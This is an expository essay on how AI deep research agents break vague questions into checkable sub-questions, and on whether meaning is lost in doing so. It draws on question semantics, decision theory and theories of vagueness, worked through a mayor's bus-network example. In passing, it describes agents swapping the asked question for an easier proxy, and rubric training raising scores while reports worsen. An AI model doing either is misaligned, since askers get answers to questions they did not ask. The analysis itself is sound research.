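# Does a vague question keep its meaning when an AI breaks it into checkable sub-questions?

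## From a vague request to checkable sub-questions

People often ask AI assistants vague questions, such as whether a policy is working, whether a supplement is worth taking, or how worried a company should be about a rival. No web page has a direct answer to these, so the assistant replaces the original question with narrower ones, finds answers to those, and writes them up as a reply. Splitting a question into several is called *decomposition*, and combining their answers to answer the original is called *aggregation*.

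The *asker* is the person the assistant works for and whose question it should answer. Economists and lawyers would call this person the *principal*. The asker's *information need* is what they want to find out, which their request may express badly. *Meaning drift* is a difference between what the sub-questions cover together and what the asker wanted to know, if the asker has not accepted that difference. Narrowing the question with the asker's agreement is therefore not meaning drift.

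### Vague, ambiguous, underspecified, open-ended

A question is *vague* if it has borderline cases that its meaning doesn't decide. This definition is more useful than the everyday one, which covers almost any difficult question. Suppose a mayor asks, "Is the new bus network working?", when ridership has gone up by 2% and half the riders grumble. More data won't settle whether that counts as working, so somebody has to decide where to draw the line.

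An *ambiguous* question has several distinct readings, each of which may be precise. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives the example "How many universities are located in Cambridge?", which could refer to the English city or the American one. Resolving this ambiguity requires choosing a city rather than setting a cutoff.

An *underspecified* question leaves out information that an answerer needs, such as a place, a period or a purpose. "Which countries widely adopted home delivery of HIV drugs?" omits the period, though it reads clearly. An asker who has the Covid-19 pandemic in mind will get the wrong list from an answer that covers twenty years. The test questions in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) include a fuller version that mentions the pandemic. In that study, reports on questions with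 such details removed met the asker's need less well, although their citations remained sound.

An *open-ended* question cannot be answered with "yes" or "no", but it can still be clear. Srikanth and colleagues class "How do people obtain the instrumental tracks of pop songs for karaoke", which asks about tracks nobody has released, as open-ended and perfectly clear. They class "Is it possible to track a child down from their address?" as poorly posed, even though it takes a yes or a no, because answerers cannot settle on one dominant reading after considering what the asker might want.

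A request can have more than one of these problems. The bus question is vague about "working" and also underspecified, since it leaves open the starting date, the comparison and whose journeys matter. The mayor can probably supply the starting date immediately, but saying where "working" begins is harder because the mayor may never have decided.

### What makes a question checkable

A question is *checkable* if people can settle in advance what evidence would answer it, so that competent people would agree on the answer. "Did at least 85% of buses run within five minutes of the timetable last month?" is checkable because two analysts with the same vehicle logs will reach the same answer, whatever their opinion of the buses. *Operationalization* means turning a question or concept into something one can observe or check, such as turning "working" into that punctuality figure. Someone had to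 choose the 85% and the five minutes, since neither appears in the mayor's question.

Assistants have practical reasons to turn a vague request into checkable sub-questions early, and one is how their search tools work. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formally describes a web search tool that returns a title, an address and a snippet for each of the top results, and a second tool that fetches the page. The agent needs something to search for, and "working" is a poor search term, whereas "bus punctuality statistics" may well turn up a table.

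Training also pushes models towards checkable questions. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. Questions with short, known answers are easy to score. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) observe in *DR Tulu* that developers trained most open deep research agents on such questions, and that this training does not extend to realistic long answers. They instead score long answers against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, which is still a list of things to check. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes a similar gap in testing, where BrowseComp, a benchmark built on verifiable answers, does not transfer to the long reports, full of separate claims, that the products deliver.

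Readers want evidence, though studies disagree about how carefully they look at it. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of user preferences among answers from models with web search, found that people favoured answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29). Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list. The results may differ because the studies had different judges and topics. Citations influence readers in all three studies, and it is much easier to attach one to a specific claim such as "boardings rose by 9%" than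 to a vague one such as "the network is working".

### How a deep research agent gets from request to report

A *deep research agent* is a language model with search tools that plans an investigation, reads many pages and writes a report with citations. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Commercial products may add a conversation with the asker before planning. The question can change at each of these steps.

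OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes an intermediate model that asks the user about preferences, goals or constraints before any research starts. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may" ask. These questions can reveal what the user needs if they are the right ones. If the assistant asks the mayor only which months to cover and how long the report should be, the answers won't reveal what the report is for.

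Next, in the developer guide's process, a model rewrites the request as a longer, more detailed prompt. OpenAI's sample instructions for this step tell the model to mark details the user has not given as open rather than invent them. But they also tell it to be as specific as possible and to list the key attributes or dimensions to consider. For a bus network, a list of key dimensions is already most of a definition of "working". Developers who use the research model through OpenAI's programming interface have to build the conversation and the rewriting themselves; otherwise, the model starts on whatever text it receives.

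Then the agent plans. Zhang and colleagues describe planning as a function that takes the initial question $q_0$ and the agent's context, and returns a sequence of subgoals or steps $[s_1, \dots, s_n]$. *DRBench* (2025) describes an agent that can do this in two ways. The lighter version breaks the main question into a small set of self-contained subqueries, and the heavier one also lists expected sources and success criteria for each area of investigation. A vague question probably changes most at this stage, because the plan fixes what will count as an answer. Zhang and colleagues judged in 2025 that plans from current models were often brittle when the question was ambiguous or the goal underspecified. They also noted that evaluators tend to score the final result and not the plan, which makes a bad plan hard to spot.

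The asker sometimes gets to see the plan. ChatGPT shows it for editing before the research begins. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the agent returns a plan for review only if the developer has switched that option on. Review helps, but a missing sub-question is much harder to notice than a bad one. A mayor who reads four sensible sub-questions about buses will find nothing wrong with any of them and could easily overlook that a fifth is missing.

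In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the agent generates search queries for subgoal $s_i$ from the plan, $s_i$ itself and the evidence so far. The original question $q_0$ is no longer an input, so anything the plan left out of it cannot reach the search. This simplifies how many real systems work. In DR Tulu, for example, a single model works from one growing context and chooses at each step whether to think, call a tool, cite or answer. The formula fits better when several agents split the work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a lead agent that analyses the query and sends out subagents to investigate different facets in parallel, and each subagent may have only its own facet to work from.

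Queries also shift towards the material that is available. A search for "complaints about buses" may turn up only complaints made by telephone, and from then on the sub-question is about telephone complaints. The agent also selects as it reads: in a passage from Anthropic that Simon Willison quotes, subagents condense the most important material for the lead agent. A finding that matters a great deal to the mayor but has little bearing on the facet can be lost at this point. ChatGPT lets the asker interrupt and refocus the run, which helps if the asker is watching.

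The last step is writing the report, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* expresses as $r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces the report $r$ from the objective $q$ and the pool of evidence $\mathcal{D}$. The question is an input again, so a good model could still detect that the evidence does not answer it. The paper judges a report by its grounding in the evidence, its consistency across sources, and its completeness with respect to $q$. Grounding and consistency depend only on the report and the evidence, so both can be high even when $q$ is wrong. Completeness does depend on $q$, but if an earlier step altered the question, a report can be complete with respect to the altered version and still not meet the asker's need. This step also aggregates the findings into a conclusion, and a report may cite good sources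 for each of four findings but none for the inference from them to "The network is working."

### What the asker has already lost

The request may be a poor copy of the need before any software touches it. Reference librarians have long known this, and the usual account comes from Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor distinguished four levels:

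- The *visceral need* is the actual but unexpressed need, perhaps only a dissatisfaction that the person could not put into words. The mayor comes back uneasy from a visit to an outlying estate.
- The *conscious need* is a description in the person's head of an ill-defined area of indecision. The mayor's thoughts wander between the estate, the people there without cars, and the jobs across town.
- The *formalized need* is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms: "Can people without cars now reach jobs by bus?"
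- The *compromised need* is the question as the person presents it to the information system, recast to suit what the system seems able to deliver. The mayor types, "Is the new bus network working?"

Taylor's levels are best treated as a vocabulary. Taylor offered them as convenient points along a continuum and said that no quantitative data about the process existed. Taylor based the first part of the study on taped interviews with librarians, but the levels did not come from those interviews. Srikanth and colleagues trace the levels to a 1962 paper by Taylor.

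The interviews include clear first requests that did not reveal what the person needed. One person asked for an address from a directory but turned out to need a search on molds. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week*, and the request grew into a company proposal on commercial aviation. A third wanted to verify that a certain place existed, but the real subject was rat repellents. These first requests were very easy to check, so a librarian could have answered each one correctly in a minute and been no help. Taylor thought that people ask such specific questions as if they were ashamed to show their ignorance. The mayor's request is too broad rather than too specific, but it also leaves out the purpose.

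Taylor advised working backwards with the inquirer from the compromised need to the formalized one, and if possible to the conscious one, before planning the search. The most useful thing to ask about was motive, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. A sensible answerer who skips this step can easily go wrong. Srikanth and colleagues reproduce a Reddit exchange in which someone asks whether chiropractors are considered doctors. The answerer discusses training and titles at some length, and the asker replies that the question was more about whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

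### The mayor's buses

Suppose the mayor's assistant gets the short version of the question and no explanation. It settles on four sub-questions. Did boardings rise? Do 85% of buses run within five minutes of the timetable? Did the cost per boarding fall? Did complaints fall? The city has good records on all four, and the assistant correctly answers yes to each. It reports that the new network is working.

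The mayor wanted to know whether people without cars can now reach jobs. None of the four answers shows whether they can. A city could get a good answer on all four by moving buses from the outlying estates to the busy streets in the centre, which might leave some people without cars worse off.

Several failures can produce a result like this one. An assistant can make a vague question precise by choosing a cutoff the asker would not have chosen. It can fill a gap in the request with a guess and not say so. *Factored cognition* is the proposal to solve hard tasks by splitting them into small parts that each make sense alone, but whoever works on a part may lack the context needed to understand its purpose. Even if every answer is correct, the set may omit something the original question needed, or the answers may be combined incorrectly. A *proxy question*, one that is easier to answer or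 check, can replace the question asked. Training against a rubric can raise the score on the listed criteria while the report gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

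## What it means for sub-questions to keep a question's meaning

The mayor's assistant chose four sensible sub-questions and answered each one correctly. The mistake was in how the four answers related to the mayor's question. Describing it exactly requires a theory of what a question means. Logicians and linguists have developed several, mainly to explain how interrogative sentences work, and these theories can also be used to test whether a set of narrow questions adds up to a broad one.

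### A question as a division of possibilities

A person can understand "The number 42 bus stops at the hospital" without knowing whether it is true, because they know what the world would have to be like for it to be true. Questions are neither true nor false, so their meaning can't be explained this way. In *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof try to explain it in terms of possible answers, starting from three principles that Hamblin published in 1958: an answer is a statement; the possible answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility; and to know what a question means is to know what counts as an answer to it.

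On this account, a question divides all possible situations into cells, one for each complete answer. Two situations share a cell if the true complete answer is the same in both. "Did boardings rise?" has two cells, while "How many boardings were there last week?" has one for every possible count. A division that puts every situation in exactly one cell is a *partition*. The notation $w \equiv_Q v$ means situations $w$ and $v$ are in the same cell of question $Q$.

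One question *entails* another if every cell of the first lies inside some cell of the second, so that any complete answer to the first also answers the second. For example, "What is Alice's phone number?" entails "Does Alice's phone number end with a 6?" (Ciardelli 2017, *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*). Asking two questions together divides the possibilities by both answers, so two situations share a cell only if both questions have the same answers in each.

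### Coverage

Sub-questions have *coverage* of a question if their answers, taken together, settle it. Let $K$ be the set of situations compatible with background knowledge. The sub-questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$ cover $Q$ given $K$ if and only if

$$\text{for all } w, v \in K:\ \text{if } w \equiv_{q_i} v \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } w \equiv_Q v.$$

In words, if any two situations fit the background knowledge and have the same answer to every sub-question, they also have the same answer to the original question. $Q$ stands for the information the asker needs, not the request as typed.

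To test the mayor's four sub-questions, we need a precise statement of the need. Suppose the assistant asks what the request is for, and the mayor decides the question is whether people without a car on the outlying estate can reach the business park by bus before the eight o'clock shift for €2 or less. We can then compare two imaginary cities, each with a new bus network.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
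| Change in boardings | up 9% | up 9% |
| Buses within five minutes of the timetable | 88% | 88% |
| Change in cost per boarding | down 6% | down 6% |
| Change in complaints | down 20% | down 20% |
| Estate to business park by eight, for €2 or less | yes | no |

City A gave the estate a direct early bus. City B moved the estate's buses to busy streets in the centre, where more people board and the short routes are easier to run on time. Complaints fell in City B partly because people who lost their bus no longer complain that it is late. All four sub-answers are the same for both cities, but the answer to the mayor's question is different. One such pair is enough to prove that the four sub-questions do not cover the mayor's question. Asking how much each figure changed would not have helped, because the percentages match as well.

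Two other sub-questions do cover it: "Does a bus from the estate reach the business park before eight?" and "Does that journey cost €2 or less?" If both have the same answers in two situations, then what the mayor wants to know must also have the same answer in those situations.

Background knowledge can supply much of the information needed to answer the original question. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, study when one question reduces to several, given a set of statements $X$ that the reasoner already accepts. Their example is "Who is John: a teacher, a scholar, or a clerk?" If $X$ includes the statement that John is at least one of these, then any two of the three yes-no questions ("Is John a teacher?" and so on) are enough, because two noes leave only the third occupation. They also require that $X$ alone does not answer the original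 question, so the sub-questions must add something.

The same mechanism can make a bad decomposition look good. If boardings could rise only when the estate's residents gained a bus to work, then "Did boardings rise?" would cover the mayor's question by itself. Boardings can rise for other reasons, but an assistant may reason as if they couldn't. A mayor reviewing the plan would look for that assumption in the list of sub-questions, but it would be in $K$.

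Leśniewski and Wiśniewski call the coverage condition *efficacy*. Any combination of possible answers to the sub-questions, one for each, must entail some answer to the original question. They add two more conditions. *Mutual soundness* means that the original question has a true answer if and only if every sub-question has one. Some questions have no true answer, such as "When did the estate's direct bus start running?" in City B, where there is no such bus. *Relative simplicity* means that no sub-question has more possible answers than the original. This makes the work easier, but a decomposition can keep the meaning without it. "When does the first bus from the estate reach the business park?" is a perfectly good sub-question, even though it has many possible answers and the mayor's question has two.

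A covering set often exists in principle. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski report a theorem that any question guaranteed to have a true answer reduces to a set of yes-no questions, and to a finite set if the original has finitely many answers. The theorem is of limited help because the yes-no questions can simply ask of each possible answer whether it is the true one, which may be no easier than answering the original. The theorem also assumes a definite list of possible answers, so it does not apply to a vague question until somebody has made the question precise.

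Splitting a question in several stages does not in itself lose meaning. If some sub-questions cover the original, and narrower ones cover each of those, then the narrowest ones cover the original. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski state this result for a single, fixed set of background statements. With several agents, the background can differ. A lead agent may use the term-time timetable while a subagent uses the one for August. Every step can then look valid even though the narrowest sub-questions don't cover the original.

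Leśniewski and Wiśniewski also distinguish a static case, where the sub-questions are fixed from the start, from a dynamic one, where later questions depend on earlier answers. Research agents that search, read and search again are closer to the dynamic case. An agent that finds no early bus from the estate can stop there, since the fare no longer matters. The bus question alone does not cover the mayor's question, because a yes would have left the fare open, but a no is enough to answer it. The test for an adaptive agent should therefore apply to each path the investigation might take, not to one fixed list.

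### Questions with several sufficient answers

The partition account assumes that a question has exactly one complete true answer in each situation. The logician Nuel Belnap called this the "unique-answer fallacy". Groenendijk and Stokhof prefer the neutral term "assumption", and leave open that there may be more than one kind of question. Everyday questions often don't fit the assumption. For example, one good route is enough to answer "How can I get to the station from here?", and a different route could answer it equally well.

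*Inquisitive semantics*, which Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Floris Roelofsen developed, removes the assumption. It represents a body of information as an *information state*, the set of situations compatible with that information. The meaning of a question $Q$ is then $\mathrm{Res}(Q)$, the set of all information states that resolve it. A person understands a question if they know what information would be enough. Coverage carries over directly:

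$$\text{for all } s \subseteq K:\ \text{if } s \in \mathrm{Res}(q_i) \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } s \in \mathrm{Res}(Q).$$

For questions with a single complete answer, this is equivalent to the definition in terms of pairs of situations. For other questions the results can differ, as an example from van Rooy's *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003) shows. Somebody asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" There are three possibilities: only the station sells them, only the palace does, or both do. The sub-question "Does the station sell them?" covers the request of anyone who wants one newspaper, because a yes sends them to the station and a no sends them to the palace. It does not cover the request of a distributor who wants a list of all the sellers, because a yes leaves open whether the palace sells them too.

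The request is worded the same way whether the asker wants one example or a full list, so an assistant has to work out which before it can tell whether its sub-questions are enough. A person who asks "How can someone on the estate get to work?" probably wants one route, while a person who asks "Which estates lost their bus?" probably wants a full list of estates.

### No excess and consistency

A plan can achieve coverage by asking about everything. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) describes a "Big Question", "What is the way things are?", whose answer would settle every other question. It covers the mayor's request but is useless as a plan. A second criterion, *no excess*, rules out idle sub-questions, which are those the assistant could drop with the rest still covering the original question. Suppose the assistant puts all six sub-questions about buses in its plan. The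 two about the estate's bus and its fare cover the mayor's question alone, so the original four are idle. Leaving them in does not change what the answers entail, but a reader may well take four pleasant statistics at the top of a report as reasons for its conclusion.

Applying the criterion takes some judgement. A second measurement of the same thing is useful only if the first might be wrong. A sub-question can also ask for more detail than the decision needs, which dropping whole sub-questions will not reveal. For example, an agent might ask for the arrival time of every bus to the second when the mayor needs to know only whether one arrives before eight. Van Rooy deals with this by ranking the less fine-grained question higher when two are equally useful for a decision.

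Software engineers meet a similar problem when they turn a client's goals into requirements. Van Lamsweerde, in *Requirements Engineering*, describes the task as getting complete, adequate, consistent and measurable requirements from incomplete, imprecise and sparse material. KAOS, van Lamsweerde's method for modelling goals, breaks a goal $G$ into subgoals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ using knowledge $D$ about the domain. A good refinement meets three conditions:

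- *Completeness:* the subgoals and $D$ together entail $G$.
- *Consistency:* the subgoals and $D$ do not contradict one another.
- *Minimality:* without any one of the subgoals, the rest and $D$ no longer entail $G$.

Completeness corresponds to coverage and minimality to no excess. Consistency applies to the assumptions behind the questions, since two questions cannot themselves contradict each other. For example, one part of an agent's plan might treat every boarding as a separate journey, while another assumes that most journeys from the estate involve a change of bus. No situation fits both assumptions, so $K$ is empty. The definition of coverage then holds for any sub-questions, because there is no pair of situations left to serve as a counterexample. Checking for consistency prevents an assistant from meeting the definition in this trivial way.

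Coverage is a stricter condition for sub-questions than completeness is for subgoals, because every possible combination of answers has to settle the original question, including combinations with a no. A complete set of subgoals guarantees the goal if all of them succeed, but if one fails, the goal may still be met. Suppose the goal is to get people to the business park by eight for €2 or less, and the subgoals are a free bus from the estate every ten minutes, starting at six. Meeting all the subgoals would achieve the goal. If the bus costs €1, one subgoal has failed, yet people can still get to work on time and within the price limit. An assistant that used these subgoals as a checklist of sub-questions and reported "no" because one item failed would be wrong.

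### When one question leads to another

Coverage is a property of a whole set, but an agent also has to judge single questions during an investigation. *Questions and Inferences* (Wiśniewski, 2001) defines a relation for this called *erotetic implication*, from the Greek for "question". A question $Q$ implies a question $Q_1$, given background statements $X$, if two conditions hold. First, if $Q$ has a true answer and the statements in $X$ are true, then $Q_1$ must have a true answer. Second, each possible answer to $Q_1$, together with $X$, must narrow the possible answers to $Q$ to a smaller, non-empty set.

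In one of Wiśniewski's examples, Andrew has left for Paris, London or Moscow. He left for Paris or London if he departed in the morning, and for Moscow if he departed in the evening. "When did Andrew depart?" is then a proper next question, although the answer "in the morning" leaves two cities possible. By contrast, "Did Andrew leave for the US?" is a useless follow-up to "Where did Andrew leave for: Chicago or New York?", because the answer "yes" rules out neither city.

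The mayor's case shows how strict the second condition is. "Did boardings rise?" fails it, as expected, because neither answer rules out anything about the estate. "Does a bus from the estate reach the business park before eight?" also fails, which seems wrong for such an obviously good sub-question. A no would settle the mayor's question, but a yes leaves both answers possible until someone checks the fare. The remedy is to ask an intermediate question about which of these holds: both the early bus and the low fare, only the bus, only the fare, or neither. The mayor's question implies this one, which in turn implies the bus question, since either answer about the bus removes two of the four possibilities. The mayor's question still does not imply the bus question directly, and Wiśniewski points out that erotetic implication is not transitive in general.

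A good sub-question can seem irrelevant until someone writes down the question that connects it to the original. If a plan lists only the final sub-questions, an asker who reviews it has to guess why each one is there.

Roberts treats conversation as a cooperative game of finding out how things are. Her *strategy of inquiry* is a series of questions arranged in a hierarchy. "What do you like?" is a superquestion of "What food do you like?", because a complete answer to the broader question would also answer the narrower one. Once speakers accept a question, they stay with it until they answer it or find that they cannot answer it for now.

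This is the converse of coverage, in which the narrow questions together answer the broad one. A decomposition that satisfies both conditions has exactly the same content as the original question. The four bus statistics satisfy neither, since someone who knew the complete truth about the estate's early bus still wouldn't know whether complaints fell. Many useful decompositions satisfy only coverage. If the answer to the mayor's question is no, that answer doesn't show whether the bus or the fare is to blame, so the two good sub-questions add a little more information than the mayor asked for, which the mayor will probably welcome.

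Roberts adds that people's practical aims, which she calls *domain goals*, generally guide which questions they take up first. This suggests that sub-questions can also be judged by whether their answers serve those aims.

### Sameness of decision

Van Rooy argues that people ask questions because the answers help them decide what to do, and that what counts as a sufficient answer depends on the decision. He repeats an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg. Jill is about to step off a plane, and a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She answers "Helsinki," which shows that she does. When a taxi driver asks her the same question as she gets out in the middle of Helsinki, she gives the same answer, and the driver concludes that she doesn't know where she is.

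In van Rooy's account, a decision problem consists of the asker's probabilities $P$, a set $A$ of available acts, and a utility $U(a,w)$ for each act $a$ in each situation $w$. Let $a^*$ be the set of situations in which no other act is strictly better than $a$. Information $C$ resolves the problem if $C \subseteq a^*$ for some act $a$, so that $a$ is a best choice in every situation that $C$ leaves open. Applied to sub-questions, this gives the standard of *sameness of decision*, which requires every combination of sub-answers that $K$ allows to identify an act that the asker could choose if fully informed.

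Imagine that the mayor can either keep the new network or restore the estate's old bus. Keeping the network is worth 10 if the residents can already reach the business park and 0 if they cannot. Restoring the bus is worth 6 if they can, since the money is then mostly wasted, and 8 if they cannot. A mayor who gives a 60% chance that they can reach it should restore the bus, because the expected utilities are

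$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6 \quad \text{for keeping}, \qquad 0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 8 = 6.8 \quad \text{for restoring}.$$

Suppose the four good statistics raise the mayor's estimate to 70%. Keeping the network then comes to 7 and restoring the bus to 6.6, so the mayor leaves the network alone. The report has changed the decision but hasn't settled it, because the mayor still sees a 30% chance that full information would reverse the choice. So the fact that someone acts on a report doesn't show that it answered their question.

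A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which van Rooy applies to questions, connects coverage and sameness of decision. One question is at least as fine-grained as another exactly when it has at least as much expected value in every decision problem. So if sub-questions cover the original, their answers will serve the asker as well as the original answer would, whatever the asker has to decide. If they don't cover it, their answers will be worth less for at least one decision. The theorem concerns questions with a single complete answer and ignores the effort of finding answers. Still, it gives a good reason to aim for coverage when the assistant doesn't know what the answer is for. An assistant that does know often needs fewer sub-questions.

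How much the two standards conflict depends on what determines a question's meaning. Van Rooy prefers the view that a question's words leave its meaning partly open and the decision problem fills in the rest. The decision then helps determine what $Q$ is in the definition of coverage, which removes much of the conflict. But van Rooy also notes that an answer could in theory resolve a decision without addressing the question at all, and sets such cases aside. Such cases can easily arise. For example, if a court orders the city to restore the estate's bus by June, the mayor knows what to do but still doesn't know whether people can get to work.

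The standard also depends on having the right list of options. If the mayor could also hire a minibus for shift workers, sub-questions that were good enough for choosing between the first two options might not help her choose among all three. And some people who ask a question have no decision to make, such as a historian who wants an explanation of why the city redesigned its buses.

### Endorsement

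Sub-questions meet the standard of *endorsement* if the asker, on reflection, would accept the answers to them as an answer to the original question. To reflect in this sense, the asker must know what the sub-questions are, what they leave out and how the assistant will combine the answers. For example, a mayor has endorsed a plan with four bus statistics if they still want those four after seeing the comparison between City A and City B, but not if they only glanced at the plan and clicked "continue".

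This standard makes the asker the authority on their own question, which seems right when nobody else can say what they wanted to know. It is also the closest of the three standards to the definition of meaning drift, which depends on the asker's acceptance.

Askers can often tell when an answer has missed the point, as the Reddit user who asked about chiropractors did, but they rarely say so. In the Reddit threads that Srikanth and colleagues examined, only 7% of comments drew a reply from the asker. A language model classified 11.9% of those replies as clearly indicating a satisfied need and 9.4% as clearly indicating an unsatisfied one. The rest gave no clear sign either way. An assistant that counts silence as acceptance will therefore be guessing most of the time.

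Unlike coverage, endorsement depends on the asker's judgment of what follows from what, which can be wrong. A mayor may wrongly believe that rising boardings mean better access for the estate, and approve a plan on that basis. Askers also approve a well-presented list more readily than a messy one. The assistant can reduce both problems by supplying a counterexample along with the plan, but it can't eliminate them, because somebody has to think of the counterexample.

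### Where the standards disagree

The two sub-questions about the early bus and its fare cover the mayor's question, and the mayor would presumably endorse them, but answering them may not settle the decision. If the mayor can restore the old bus only by closing a night route, the choice also depends on who uses the night route, which the mayor can't learn from either answer.

Sameness of decision can hold when the other two kinds of sameness fail. Suppose someone asks, "Should I forgive my brother?", and a friend knows from long experience that this person always forgives people who pay back what they owe, and never regrets it. The answer to "Has he paid you back?" would be enough to identify the right act. But it wouldn't settle whether the brother deserves forgiveness, if that is what the asker has in mind, and the asker would probably be annoyed to be told that the two questions were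 the same.

Endorsement can fail when the other two conditions hold. Suppose the estate has its early bus at the €2 fare if and only if the Mill Lane depot is open, and the mayor's choice depends only on access. "Is the depot open?" then covers the question and settles the decision. The mayor may still refuse to endorse it, because residents will want an explanation and the depot's status won't give them one.

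The mayor might also knowingly accept a sub-question that doesn't fully cover the original question. If the fare data won't arrive until spring, the mayor could agree that for now the assistant should check only whether an early bus exists. A yes wouldn't settle what to do, but this isn't meaning drift, because the mayor accepted the gap. It would be meaning drift if the assistant had made the same choice alone and reported that people can get to work.

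The best standard depends on what the asker will do with the answer. Coverage suits requests whose answers other people will read and reuse, such as a briefing for a whole council, because the assistant cannot foresee every decision the answer will inform. Sameness of decision suits a single practical choice between known options, such as two trains, where a complete answer could take a lot of effort without changing the choice.

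For evaluative requests such as "Is the new bus network working?", the asker has to endorse a more definite question before there is anything for sub-questions to cover, because the word "working" doesn't determine which situations count as a "yes". Once the mayor has agreed that the question is about the estate, the eight o'clock shift and a €2 fare, the assistant can check coverage without further help.

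## Making a question precise without changing it

Until the mayor settled on a definite question, "working" had no exact meaning for the sub-questions to keep. But some precise versions would have been wrong even then, such as one that counted a network with no buses as a success.

For example, a baker who walks to work at four in the morning is thinking of renting a flat and asks an assistant, "Is this neighbourhood safe?"

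### Sharpening that respects the clear cases

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) describes vagueness as, very roughly, a deficiency of meaning. In one example, the invented word "nice" applies to numbers above 15 and not to numbers below 13. Its meaning leaves open whether it applies to 13, 14 or 15. Speakers could settle those three cases by a further decision, which Fine calls "an extension, not change, in the meaning" of the word.

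A *precisification* is a way of making a vague expression more precise. It is *admissible* if it fits what the expression already means, so whatever was definitely true must stay true and whatever was definitely false must stay false. *Supervaluationism*, the theory Fine defends, holds that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "16 is nice" is therefore true, while "14 is nice" is neither true nor false.

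Precisifications must also preserve connections between borderline cases. Fine imagines a blob on the border of pink and red. Speakers could draw the line so that the blob is pink or so that it is red, but no admissible line makes it both. Similarly, if one street is at least as safe as another in every respect the baker cares about, no admissible line counts only the second as "safe". An assistant that uses one cutoff for this neighbourhood and a stricter one for the next can break that connection, even if each cutoff is reasonable by itself.

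On this theory, an assistant may sharpen a question if the result is an admissible precisification of the original. If the result reverses a clear case or breaks a connection, it is a different question. The theory also suggests when the assistant needs to consult the asker. It can answer yes if every admissible line gives a yes, but if the answer depends on the line, the asker has to choose.

The test has two limits. The boundary between clear and borderline cases is usually vague too, a problem known as higher-order vagueness. A sharper question can also sort every familiar case correctly for the wrong reason. If the safe neighbourhoods the baker knows are exactly the expensive ones, a question about rents will sort them all correctly, but it would misclassify a safe neighbourhood with low rents.

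### Replacing a concept

Sometimes people have good reasons to overrule a clear case. The everyday concept of a fish once applied to whales, and biologists excluded them because the new classification was more useful for research. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement *explication*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four things Carnap wanted from the new concept, all of them matters of degree:

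- *Similarity:* it preserves the intended uses of the old concept, though considerable differences are allowed.
- *Exactness:* it has clearer and more explicit rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness:* it is useful in theories, for example in stating general laws.
- *Simplicity:* it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) works through Carnap's own example of replacing "warmer", as judged by touch, with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers provide exact rules for applying the concept, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases.

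There is no single correct explication, because different purposes call for different replacements. Carnap therefore wanted people to clarify their purpose with examples before they started. When Alfred Tarski made "true" precise, he was defining the word as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "a true friend". An assistant skips this step if it turns "safe" into a crime rate without finding out who wants to be safe, and when.

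The baker also doesn't need general laws about neighbourhoods. Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which serves theoretical purposes, from making a concept more exact for purely practical ones. Pinder proposes judging a new concept's fruitfulness by the aim for which it was introduced, which extends Carnap's requirement fairly naturally to practical questions. By that standard, a version of "safe" is fruitful for the baker if it helps her decide about the flat.

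### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one does not solve a philosophical problem about the ordinary concept. It only changes the subject. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. In Pinder's reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A philosophical puzzle arises when reasoning with an ordinary concept seems sound but leads to a conclusion that seems unacceptable.
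2. To solve it, someone must show that a step is faulty or that the conclusion is acceptable after all, and explain why it seemed otherwise.
3. Ordinary concepts serve many purposes, and the puzzles come from how those purposes interact. A concept designed for science serves fewer purposes, so the puzzle does not arise for it.
4. The absence of a puzzle about the new concept does not explain what went wrong in reasoning with the old one.
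5. Replacing the old concept therefore leaves the original puzzle unsolved.

Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, so it seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong about the temperature. But that doesn't show that either is wrong about warmth.

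Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for others. He pointed out that nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. He also thought that many traditional puzzles came from imprecise language, so that little is lost when they disappear.

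The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's was. This seems right, but Maher also gave a better defence of explication. Trying to state a precise version of a question often reveals that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. And if the precise concept has agreed with the ordinary one in other cases, a result about the precise concept is some evidence about the ordinary one. One can then translate the argument back into ordinary terms and see whether it still seems sound.

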